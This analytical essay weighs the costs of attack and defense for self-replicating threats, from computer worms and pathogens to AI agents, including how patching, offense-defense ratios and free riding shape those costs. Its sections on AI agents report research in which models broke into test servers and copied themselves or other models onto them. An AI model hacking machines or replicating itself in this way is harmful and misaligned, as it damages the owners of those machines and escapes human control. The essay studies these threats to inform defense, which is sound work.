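# Do Self-Replicating Attacks Scale for Free? The Costs of Attack and Defense for Worms, Pathogens and AI Agents

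## What makes an attack self-replicating, and how its costs are counted

A self-replicating attack spreads by using what it finds in its victims to make copies of itself. Computer worms and contagious diseases do this, and in 2026 researchers showed AI agents doing it on test networks. Its demands on the attacker are quite unlike those of an ordinary break-in. A skilled intruder who breaks into companies one at a time has to study each network, find a way in and get past its defenses, so the hundredth company may take nearly as much work as the first. In November 1988, a student released a single program, the Morris worm, onto the early internet. It copied itself from machine to machine, with no extra work from the student for each new infection, and infected an estimated 6,000 machines, according to IEEE's *Computer worms*. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson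 and Weaver, 2002) estimates that it infected 10% of all internet hosts.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between these two ways of working. Expert teams can tailor an attack to a particular target, but this takes so many hours that they tend to choose targets worth a lot of money. Worms reach huge numbers of machines, but only those with the flaws their authors planned for. Guan and colleagues built an AI-driven worm meant to escape this trade-off, and they put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero. If that is right, and defenders still pay for every machine they protect, attackers gain an advantage from scale alone. How accurate the zero figure is depends on which costs are counted and who pays them.

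### Fixed, marginal and average cost

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself using resources from its surroundings. A host is a computer, device, person or animal that a replicator can enter and use to make copies.

The attacker's fixed cost, F, is what the attacker spends before reaching the first host, such as on finding a software flaw and then writing and testing a program that uses it. F stays the same however many hosts follow. The marginal cost per host, c, is what the attacker spends or gives up to reach one more host. An attacker who pays no cash for another host may still lose something by taking it, such as the secrecy of the flaw. Reaching n hosts costs F + cn, so the average cost per host is F/n + c.

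The figures below are invented. All three attackers have a fixed cost of $100,000 and differ only in c.

| Hosts reached (n) | Average cost, c = $0 | Average cost, c = $1 | Average cost, c = $10,000 (break-ins by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,001 | $110,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,001 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $11 | $10,010 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $1.10 | $10,000.10 |

As n grows, F/n approaches zero and the average cost per host approaches c. The total cost of a large enough attack therefore depends mostly on c, so even a small error in c can change it a great deal. If the fixed cost is $100,000 and each host adds $1, the per-host costs make up more than 90% of the total at a million hosts.

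### Copying, broadcasting and replicating

Many things have a low marginal cost without being replicators. A company that sells a word processor, for example, spends heavily to develop it and almost nothing on each download, but a downloaded copy doesn't help produce the next one.

To draw this line, Webster and Malcolm (2007), in *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, treat reproduction as requiring a description of the thing and machinery that turns the description into a new one, and ask which of these the thing supplies for itself. A page in a photocopier supplies neither, since the copier both reads and prints it. The T4 bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, carries its own description in its genes and injects them into a bacterium, whose machinery then builds more viruses. A replicator therefore need not be self-sufficient. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point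 out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that nearly every replicator takes some materials, energy or information from outside; human beings, for example, have to get vitamin C from their food. The effect on the attacker's budget depends on who supplies the missing part and whether the attacker has to pay for it.

Broadcasting is easier to mistake for replication than copying is, because it also reaches enormous numbers of targets without a person attending to each. But the sender works from one or a few places, and the targets don't pass the attack on. Spammers paid $20 to $50 per million emails, according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, a press article on the economics of spam. That puts c at a few thousandths of a cent. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines is also cheap. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues estimated that one fast fiber-optic line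 could probe the entire address space, about 4.3 billion addresses, in two hours. An attacker with a good connection and an automated exploit (a working method of using a software flaw to gain access to a machine) can therefore do much of what a worm does without any self-copying.

Replication must therefore contribute more than low cost. One contribution is that the victim supplies the resources for the next copy. A broadcaster pays for servers and bandwidth as long as the attack goes on, whereas a worm's next copy runs on the victim's processor, electricity and connection. Biological replicators similarly depend on their hosts. They encode the information needed for their own replication, as *Viroids and Viroid-like Circular RNAs* explains, but rely on cells for energy and building blocks.

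Copies also get to places the attacker cannot reach directly. Most organizations put a firewall, a filter on incoming traffic, between their machines and the internet, so a server scanning from outside can reach few of the machines behind it. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) note in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* that a worm that scans nearby addresses more often than distant ones needs to breach the firewall only once, and can then scan the whole local network from inside. The Nimda worm of 2001, which spread through email and infected web pages as well as by scanning, crossed firewalls this way.

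Then there is growth. Every new host becomes another attacker, and Staniford and colleagues modeled the spread of Code Red, a worm that infected some 300,000 machines in 2001, with the equation

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

where a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and K is the number of new hosts that each infected host takes per hour at the start. The factor a is the contribution of replication: the more machines the worm holds, the faster it takes others, until few remain. A single scanning server has no such factor. It starts at its top speed and slows down as uninfected targets become scarce.

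The speed-up depends on the copies searching in different places. The first version of Code Red grew only linearly because a programming mistake sent every copy through the same sequence of addresses. Having many attackers also makes defense harder. Defenders can block a single site that distributes malicious code, but Weaver and colleagues observe that there is no one source to remove when every copy distributes it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) likewise write that stopping an AI agent that spreads by itself means disabling every copy.

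### Some hard cases

Mass phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is broadcasting, because the victims' computers do not send the next round of messages. The Melissa email worm of 1999 also needed the recipient to act, by opening an attachment, but it then mailed itself onward from the victim's machine, which makes it a replicator. Specialists disagree on whether to call such a program a worm. Weaver and colleagues do, while IEEE reserves the word for programs that spread without direct user interaction. The label does not change the attacker's costs. Waiting for a click slows the spread, but the attacker pays nothing for the click.

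Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Some ransomware replicates itself and some doesn't, so what a program does to its victims is a poor guide to how it spreads. An attack is not self-replicating when a crew breaks into each company by hand, chooses which machines to lock and then negotiates. Copying the program is cheap, and the marginal cost is the crew's working hours. WannaCry, by contrast, was ransomware that spread as a worm, and in 2017 it hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

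A worm in the full sense is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. Guan and colleagues divide the work into discovery (finding reachable machines and what they run), exploitation (getting in) and replication (starting a copy that can repeat all three steps). A program that performs only the first two does not increase the number of attacking machines.

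A release of anthrax counts as a broadcast here, because c is a cost per host and only copying between hosts matters. The bacteria replicate inside the body using its resources, but the disease does not spread from person to person the way a contagious disease does, so the attacker has to deliver the bacteria to everyone the attack is to infect. A contagious virus replicates both within and between hosts, because each infected person's cells build the virus that infects others.

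An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication for such agents as deploying a complete, working replica (model weights, application code and runtime environment) onto other machines without human supervision. Air and colleagues also require that the copies repeat the process. An agent that rents servers and installs itself on them can satisfy both definitions, but it pays for each machine instead of taking it from a victim, so the marginal cost of each copy is the rent. That cost would not be zero even if the agent stole the money, because money spent on one server can't be spent on anything else.

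Air and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic that had no access to its own weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. They therefore had it break into a server and install Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. It often succeeded, but the server then ran a copy of Qwen, so Claude had not replicated itself. The Qwen models that the team tested could copy their own weights, and some of those copies went on to attack further machines.

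### Who bears the cost

"Zero marginal cost" means zero cost to the attacker. Someone else bears the cost of the electricity, bandwidth or body that a replicator uses.

An attack that uses self-replicating malware can cost other people far more than it costs the attacker. In September 2016, a flood of junk traffic knocked the website of Brian Krebs, a security journalist, offline for nearly four days. The traffic came from 24,000 security cameras, video recorders and routers infected with Mirai, a program that spreads by itself. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the attacker had rented these devices for a few hundred dollars. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later infected several devices in a closed test environment, measured the extra power and bandwidth they used, and estimated that the attack cost the devices' owners about $324,000, or $13.50 per device. If "a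 few hundred dollars" was $300, the attacker paid a little over one cent per device. Akamai, which was protecting the site for free, estimated that continuing to do so would have cost it millions of dollars.

The $13.50 estimate is uncertain. The added power use was almost negligible, so nearly all of the figure is estimated bandwidth, which most customers without a monthly data cap would never see on a bill. Krebs suspected that the number was too high. The researchers replied that internet providers still have to supply the bandwidth and will probably pass the cost on in higher fees. Even if the true figure was a tenth of their estimate, the owners bore about a hundred times what the attacker paid. But each owner's share is so small that it gives them very little reason to secure a camera. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people other than those whose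 actions cause it.

An attack can impose large costs on others without replicating. Spam is ordinary broadcasting, yet Reiley and Rao, in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that society loses $100 for every $1 of profit a spammer makes. That ratio is at least 100 times that of automobile pollution and three times that of car theft. A large gap between society's losses and the attacker's profit is therefore weak evidence that an attack replicates.

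Damage is separate from the costs of attack and defense. The 2017 worm NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. That figure covers victims' losses, but not what the attacker spent or what defenders had already spent on keeping worms out. Comparing it with the attacker's spending would show how much harm a dollar of attack can do, but not how much defenders must spend to stop it.

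The second question is about the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones in which a state has to invest $3 million to defeat a neighbor's $1 million defense, a balance of 3:1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the ratio, dividing the defender's spending by the least the attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. They stress that the ratio applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and that it can change as both sides spend more. Other writers use "offense-defense balance" to mean the extent of damage or the defender's vulnerability, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025)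 concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible or even desirable. If the balance is defined by spending, an attacker who spends something trivially has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) acknowledges. Many of the people whose cameras Mirai took over had spent nothing on defense and still had the factory password in place.

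## The argument that copying gives the attacker an advantage

A new password would have kept Mirai out of many of those cameras, but each owner had to set one, whereas the program's author wrote it only once. The argument that copying favors attackers starts from this contrast. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The attacker pays the fixed cost, F, once.
2. Each further host costs the attacker about nothing, so c is close to zero.
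3. Defenders pay d for every host.
4. The attacker's gain, or the harm to victims, grows with the number of hosts.

It follows that the cost ratio, the defenders' total cost divided by the attacker's, rises without limit as the attack spreads. People who make the argument usually also infer that the attacker has the advantage. The claim about costs follows arithmetically from premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 matters for the claim about advantage, because an attacker has no reason to want a millionth host if it brings no further gain.

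### Who makes the argument

Guan and colleagues apply this argument to AI worms. Their worm runs its AI model on victims' machines, and they write that the resulting zero marginal cost creates a "destabilizing economic asymmetry" between attackers and defenders. Their abstract infers the asymmetry directly from the zero marginal cost, without stating premise 3. They accept that ordinary worms already spread at near-zero marginal cost. The novelty they claim concerns n more than c, because a worm that works out its own way into each machine takes longer to run out of hosts than one with a fixed set of exploits. In a summary for general readers, Guan and colleagues conclude that every machine on the internet becomes a potential target, even if only as a place to launch the next attack.

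The biological version of the argument is just as common. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building more powerful AI, contrasts a virus, "literally a self-replicating machine", with a vaccine, which takes a lot of effort to make and distribute. Producing the vaccine is the shared cost G, and distributing it is d. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum post, quotes a similar comparison by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He says biological agents "spread rapidly on their own", while defense requires detection, vaccination and treatment. Both comparisons mix cost with speed, although a vaccine that is cheap per dose can still come too late, and a slow outbreak may leave time to pay for an expensive one.

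A forerunner of the argument appears in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. Anderson imagines that Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer for the Irish Republican Army and Brian has to stop him. The software has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug. Anderson writes that Brian, with 10 million hours of testing, finds 100,000 bugs in that year and has only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. (Anderson's inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which is even worse for Brian.) He concludes that even an attacker with moderate resources can break any large and complex system. In a postscript on the attacks of September 11, he adds that attackers who can strike anywhere have a "huge economic advantage" over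 defenders who have to defend everywhere.

Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that people sometimes trace the field of security economics to this work, and Guan and colleagues cite it when they introduce the attacker's marginal cost. But it contains only part of the argument. Paddy benefits from a low F, the cost of finding one way in, but nothing in the story copies itself. When Anderson discusses high fixed costs and low marginal costs, he is describing software companies. A worm combines the two situations because it is both an attack and a piece of software.

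### How the ratio changes with the number of hosts

For n hosts, the cost ratio is

(G + dn) / (F + cn)

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns this into (G/n + d) / (F/n + c). As n grows, G/n and F/n shrink toward zero, and the outcome depends on c and d:

- If c is zero and d is positive, the ratio grows without limit. Each further host adds d/F to it.
- If both are positive, the ratio approaches d/c.
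- If d is zero and c is positive, the ratio falls toward zero, because only the attacker pays for each further host.

The ratio starts near G/F and moves steadily toward its limit. Its slope has the same sign as dF − cG, so when c is positive, the ratio rises only if d/c is greater than G/F. If defenders have spent heavily on a shared defense, the ratio can fall as the attack spreads, even though each host adds to their costs.

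If an attacker spends F = $1 million up front and nothing per host, while defenders have no shared cost and pay $50 per host, each side has spent $1 million at 20,000 hosts. At a million hosts, the defenders have spent $50 million, 50 times as much as the attacker. If each host also costs the attacker $10, the ratio of defender to attacker spending is about 4.5 at a million hosts and never passes 5. The last column below shows the reverse case, in which defenders spend $5 million on a shared defense that costs nothing to install. F is $1 million throughout.

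| Hosts (n) | c = $0, d = $50, G = $0 | c = $10, d = $50, G = $0 | c = $10, d = $0, G = $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 4.55 | 0.45 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000 | 4.995 | 0.005 |
| Limit | none | 5 | 0 |

No real attack has a c of exactly zero, but a small enough c makes no practical difference. When G is zero, the ratio reaches half its limit at n = F/c hosts, which is 100,000 hosts if c is $10 and 100 million if c is one cent. A worm that costs its author one cent per host and stops at a million hosts has a ratio of 49.5, compared with 50 if c were zero. Even with c at zero, the ratio can't grow without limit, because the number of vulnerable hosts is finite. It can't exceed the defenders' total bill for all those hosts divided by F.

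### Does a high ratio give the attacker an advantage?

In the example, a million owners spend $50 each. If each machine is worth $5,000, they have spent $50 million to protect $5 billion of property, which may be worthwhile. An owner who stands to lose the full $5,000 gains on average if the protection lowers the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point. The attacker's spending doesn't affect this calculation. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) calls it misguided to assess costs alone, and proposes comparing the benefit of attack less its cost with the benefit of defense less its cost. Some formal models count both benefits and costs. In the simulations in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), success is worth 4 to the attacker and costs the defender 8, both illustrative values.

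*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that high spending on defense may make it harder for attackers to do damage, even though people cite it as evidence that attackers have the advantage.

Anderson's example shows that the ratio of effort alone does not determine who wins. Brian does 10,000 hours of testing for every hour of Paddy's. If both work 100 times as long, the number of bugs Paddy can expect to know of that Brian has missed rises from one to about 37. If both work 1,000 times as long, it falls to about 0.05, because Brian has by then found nearly all the bugs. Growth in investment on both sides favors the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and foreign policy, explains that extra effort at first helps the attacker find flaws the defender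 has missed, but in the long run the defender finds them all.

This depends on defenders repairing what they find without breaking anything else. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents under a version of that constraint, in live contests where they attacked other systems and defended their own. When a defense counted as successful only if services stayed available, the rates of successful defense and initial break-ins did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which the paper describes as near-parity. These contests tested single encounters under shared constraints. An attacker who can reach a million hosts with no more resources than it takes to reach one could still have an advantage that such contests would not show.

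There is a good reply on behalf of the argument: low attack costs deprive defenders of one way to win, which is to make attacks unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the condition. If an attack costs c_a, a success brings b_a and defenders block a share p of attempts, attacking stops paying once

p > 1 − c_a/b_a

An attack that costs $10 per attempt and earns $100 when it succeeds loses money if defenders block more than 90% of attempts. If each attempt costs $1, they have to block more than 99%. If attempts cost nothing, any imperfect defense leaves the attacker some profit.

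The fixed cost weakens this conclusion. Before starting, an attacker has to consider the average cost per attempt, F/n + c, where n now counts attempts. If an attacker spends $1 million to try a million machines worth $10 each, each attempt costs $1 even if c is zero, so blocking more than 90% of attempts is enough to deter the attack. With 100 million machines to try, defenders would have to block more than 99.9%. Scale therefore helps the attacker here, but only gradually, and mostly when there are very many targets.

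Defenders can also try to raise c. *Security Without Detection* (2025) analyzes a defense that requires computing work and time for each attempt, and estimates that attackers would spend about 29,000 times as much as the defender. But this works only against attackers who need repeated access. The paper excludes attacks that succeed in a single attempt and states whose marginal costs are close to zero. A worm might also avoid the expense by doing the computing work on its victims' machines.

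Another problem with the ratio is that its numerator adds up spending by many defenders. In the example, a million people pay $50 each, and each of them decides whether $50 is too much. The $50 million total would be a burden on a single defender only if one organization owned all the machines. The $50 may also protect against more than one attacker. If ten attackers each spend $1 million and the same $50 protects a machine against all of them, the ratio at a million hosts is 5 instead of 50.

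However, dividing the bill among many people weakens defense in another way. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. This externality matters more for a replicator than for other attacks, because each unprotected host can attack the others. A million separate owners have little reason to take those later infections into account, as a single owner of all the machines would. The objection is right that the $50 million is not one defender's loss, but it doesn't show that defenders will spend the $50.

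An attack with a low marginal cost can still be too expensive for many attackers to start. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of attackers and defenders who invest in AI, separates the cost of each unit of the attacker's effort from the fixed cost of adopting AI. If this fixed cost, F, were $100 million instead of $1 million in the worked example, costs would become equal only at two million hosts, and very few criminals could afford to start. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, shows how much work a demanding attack can take. The security company Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people spent six months on the code, not counting management or the staff needed to build test systems.

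But once one person or state has paid F, others may be able to copy the result. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, which had leaked before either worm appeared. Guan and colleagues evidently worry about this kind of reuse, since they withheld the name of their AI model and much of the design of the software around it. Stolen tools go out of date, however. A simple change by defenders can make a tool useless, and then somebody has to pay for a new one. A high F is therefore better protection against attacks that need new, secret methods than against those that can use old ones.

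Finally, the attacker's gains may not grow with n. Stuxnet acted only on particular Siemens control systems and did nothing but reproduce on other computers. Infecting ten times as many office computers would not have destroyed any more centrifuges. When gains level off like this, a rising cost ratio reflects the defenders' expenses much more than the attacker's success.

A weaker form of premise 4 holds. When c is zero, any gain from the next host makes it worth taking, so gains don't have to grow as fast as n. A host can also be useful as a route to another target. Stuxnet's makers let it spread through Iran because they needed it to reach a plant that had no internet connection, and it could get there on removable drives. An attacker who wants to cause harm rather than make money may also value every additional victim. The premise therefore depends heavily on the attacker's aims, which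 the cost ratio doesn't include.

### Two estimates, $1.32 and $131

Few people have tried to calculate such a ratio from real prices. Malone (2012) did so in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, because he knew of no earlier study. He estimated that defenders spend $1.32 for each dollar an attacker spends, and also gave an aggregate figure of $131.

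The $1.32 figure compares one attacker with one defender at the low end of the cost estimates. The defender pays $35,625 for a third of a network specialist's annual salary and some basic equipment. The attacker pays $27,070, nearly all of it for a quarter of a security specialist's annual salary. At the high end, with a team on each side, the ratio of defense cost to attack cost is 2.62. These figures depend heavily on the assumed working hours. If the low-cost attacker also worked for a third of the year, the attack would cost slightly more than the defense.

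Malone needed the number of attackers to get the aggregate, but nobody knew it. He took Symantec's figure of 82 targeted attacks on companies per day and multiplied it by the 5.7 million companies in the United States, to get 470 million attacks per day. He then timed a scanning program and found that one computer could scan about 11,000 addresses in a day. The attacks would take 42,815 computers if they scanned for 24 hours a day, or 128,445 if they scanned for eight. Counting each computer as one attacker, the midpoint is about 85,600 attackers, or one for every 67 companies.

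Those 67 companies account for almost all of the difference between the two headline figures. Multiplying the two pair ratios, 1.32 and 2.62, by 67 gives about 88 and 175, and Malone averaged these to get 131. Dividing his total for all defenders by his total for all attackers instead gives about 161. In the cost ratio, he set c and G to zero and n to 67. The calculation therefore assumes premises 2 and 3, so its result can't be evidence for them.

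The assumed number of attackers is also very unreliable. Symantec's 82 attacks per day looks like a total for all companies, but Malone applied it to each company separately. His scanner was also several thousand times slower than the fiber-optic line Staniford and colleagues had described ten years earlier. With lines like that, about nine attackers could do all the scanning, and the same method would put the ratio above a million. The defense total of about $1.8 trillion is no more believable, since it is more than a third of the companies' entire payroll. Malone calls it high and stresses that the model is theoretical.

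Malone also applied his approach to two real attacks. In one of them, in 2007, floods of junk traffic disabled Estonian government, bank and news websites for weeks. He estimated that renting the machines for this attack cost $72,000, and compared that with $30.5 million of defense spending, a ratio of 424. But the $30.5 million is mainly an estimate of the Estonian government's security budget for the whole year, based on American spending patterns. That budget also paid for protection against every other threat.

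For Stuxnet, Malone estimates $4.7 million for the attack and $34.3 million for the defense, a ratio of 7.3. Slayton concludes instead that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. They disagree largely because they count different costs. Malone's attack budget covers ten salaries for four years, computing, one centrifuge and a 25% allowance for secrecy. It has no separate entry for intelligence about the plant, which Slayton considers the main expense. Malone's defense figure includes physical security and rests on an average of three rough estimates of Iran's nuclear budget, one of them from a remark in a speech by President Ahmadinejad.

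Two cases would be a small sample even with good data, and both are famous attacks that Malone regarded as complete successes. The sample leaves out failed attacks, on which the attackers may have wasted a great deal of money. Only Stuxnet replicated itself onto its victims' machines as part of the attack he priced, and its ratio is much lower than the other's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude, so the choice of which attacks to price can change the ratio far more than the step from $1.32 to $131.

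## Whether defenders must pay for every host

The third premise holds that defenders pay d for every host, but they need to do some of the work only once. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, released an emergency update for two flaws that let an attacker take full control of a server. They wrote the fix once, and anyone could download it. But nearly 70% of websites needed the update, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), and somebody had to make sure it was installed on each server.

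### Costs that defenders share and costs they pay per host

The shared defense cost, G, includes writing a patch, writing a detection signature (a pattern by which security software recognizes a known attack), and designing a programming language that rules out common memory errors. Copying the finished patch, signature or language costs almost nothing. The defense cost per host, d, covers work at each machine, such as testing the patch with the owner's other software, installing it, restarting, and replacing a device too old to accept it.

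Defenders can sometimes move a cost from d to G. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, switched on firewall rules against the PHP attacks at 3:02 a.m. UTC. One set of rules could protect its customers' sites before their owners had installed anything. But such a filter stops only the attacks it recognizes, and only for sites whose traffic passes through it.

Automatic updates have a similar effect on installation costs. In the earlier example, a million owners spent $50 each against an attacker who had spent $1 million, a ratio of 50. Suppose the software's maker instead spends $2 million on a patch and a system that installs it automatically, and this cuts the cost per host to $0.50. The defenders then spend $2.5 million in total, including $500,000 across the million hosts, and the ratio falls to 2.5. In both columns below, the attacker spends $1 million up front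 and nothing per host.

| Hosts (n) | Ratio with updates by hand (G = $0, d = $50) | Ratio with automatic updates (G = $2 million, d = $0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 2.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000 | 52 |

Updating by hand is cheaper below about 40,000 hosts. Above that, automatic updating soon saves a great deal. The ratio still has no upper limit, but it now reaches 50 only at 96 million hosts, which would require a very widespread flaw.

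Defenders can reuse the update system for the next flaw. If the system cost $1.8 million of the $2 million and the patch cost $200,000, a second attack through a new flaw costs the defenders another $700,000, while the attacker must spend another $1 million developing it.

The $0.50 per host is hard to estimate because much of it is the cost of failed updates. If one machine in a thousand fails to restart and each failure costs $500 to fix, failures alone add $0.50 per host. If a rushed patch fails ten times as often, failures add $5 per host, and the ratio at a million hosts is at least 7.

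One such failure came on November 17, 2026, when an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to come back up. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports his remark along with outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix, and Apple blamed an internal update, but neither tied the problem to a security patch. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages. The NSA outage is the only one of these that an official blamed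 on the rush to patch, and nobody has published what it cost.

Owners can also avoid an attack by switching a machine off, but then they can't use it. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security agencies told PHP users to patch at once or take their systems offline, and some government websites went offline that day.

Replacing old devices can cost more than the patch and the update system combined. Suppose 5% of the million machines in the example can't update automatically, and each costs $50 to replace. Replacing those 50,000 machines would cost their owners $2.5 million and double the ratio to about 5. When most updates are automatic, the total cost depends heavily on the few machines that can't receive them.

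### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can also spend G on looking for flaws before attackers find them. The scaling pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which growing investment first helps the attacker and later the defender, comes from a model of this search. A piece of software has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, in units that each find one flaw on average. The attacker's expected number of zero-days, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't, is

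E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the result is:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
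| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attacker and defender both put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws. As their effort grows, the defender eventually finds so many that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter one.

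The model simplifies by assuming that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns to effort. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when they use similar automated tools. The assumption about new flaws is probably the hardest to meet, since programmers keep writing code. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automation would decisively favor defense if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

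The model also assumes, more importantly for premise 3, that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. "The defender" here means everyone with an interest in patching, taken together. The model therefore covers G and sets d to zero. Two months before WannaCry appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the worm used. In the model, that flaw would already have been useless to an attacker.

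To include d, one can treat each host as a point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's more general version, in which an attacker and a defender compete over many separate points. They list four conditions that together produce the scaling pattern. Full defense of a point stops the attack there, and the defender can afford full defense everywhere. If the defender spends less than that, some points are open. The attacker's overall success is close to zero when success at every point is close to zero.

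The first condition still holds when the attack copies itself, because a patch that closes a flaw stops every copy of a worm that exploits it. Full defense of every host is harder to afford. The attacker pays F to reach all the hosts, but the defender pays G plus dn to protect them, so matching the attacker's spending no longer guarantees equal coverage.

Even a small, constant failure rate can prevent the defender from catching up. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defense as an example. If each interceptor has the same chance of missing and both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through, so the defender never reaches the stage at which more investment helps. The same can happen with software updates. If 2% of machines miss every update, an exploit can enter 20,000 machines out of a million and 2 million out of 100 million.

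The last condition also becomes less reassuring. In Anderson's example, after both sides had worked 1,000 times as long, the attacker could expect to know of only 0.05 bugs that the defender had missed. If a worm can use each bug to infect a million computers, rather than just one, the attacker can expect 50,000 infections.

The model also has only one round, whereas replication takes many. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that further rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth, and they left attacks with pathogens to future work. With worms, further rounds can help both attackers and defenders. Machines that a worm infects in one round attack others in the next, without further spending by its author, but patched machines never do. If half the owners patch before the release of a worm that scans at random, each copy finds new victims half as fast, so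 K in the equation for Code Red is half as large. The worm then takes twice as long to infect the same share of the remaining machines, which gives their owners more time to patch.

### When one person's patch protects others

An owner who patches therefore protects other people too, and may do less than would be best for everyone. How much less depends on the way people's efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases, using the walls of a city:

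- **Total effort.** The wall is as strong as the sum of everyone's work on it.
- **Weakest link.** The wall's height varies, and the enemy comes in at the lowest point.
- **Best shot.** The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

Each person chooses an effort x to maximize

v·P(E) − k·x

where v is what a working system is worth to that person, k is the cost of a unit of effort, and P(E) is the probability that the system works. E is the sum of all the efforts in the first case, the smallest in the second and the largest in the third.

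Suppose three owners each value the system at $100, a unit of effort costs them $5, $20 and $50, and P(E) = 1 − e^(−E). If an owner's effort alone decides the outcome, the owner gains by adding effort until P reaches 1 − k/v, which is 95%, 80% and 50% for the three owners. With total effort or best shot, the $5 owner raises P to 95% and the other two do nothing, because P is already above the levels at which they would stop. With weakest link, the $50 owner stops at 50%, and extra effort by the others would not raise P.

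| Case | Who sets the level | Reliability when each owner decides alone | Best reliability for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort or best shot | The $5 owner | 95% | 98.3% |
| Weakest link | The $50 owner | 50% | 75% |

Even 50% is optimistic, because any lower level is also stable in the weakest-link case. Nobody gains by doing more than the least careful person. Varian treats the highest stable level as the likely one because everyone prefers it.

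Adding owners raises reliability under total effort but lowers it under weakest link. For example, a fourth owner would raise reliability to 98% under total effort if their effort cost $2 a unit, and would lower it to 10% under weakest link if it cost $90. These effects come from differences between owners. Varian finds that in the weakest-link case, if everyone has the same costs and values, the number of owners makes no difference and owners who decide separately do as well as a coordinated group.

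Writing a patch is a best-shot problem, because one good patch is enough for everybody. Installing patches is a weakest-link problem when one unpatched machine exposes what all the others protect, as can happen in a company whose computers share passwords or customer data. Across the whole internet, installation is more like a total-effort problem, since each patched machine is one fewer victim and one fewer source of attacks. The match is inexact, because in a total-effort problem one person can make up for another's neglect by doing more, but an owner gains nothing by patching the same computer twice.

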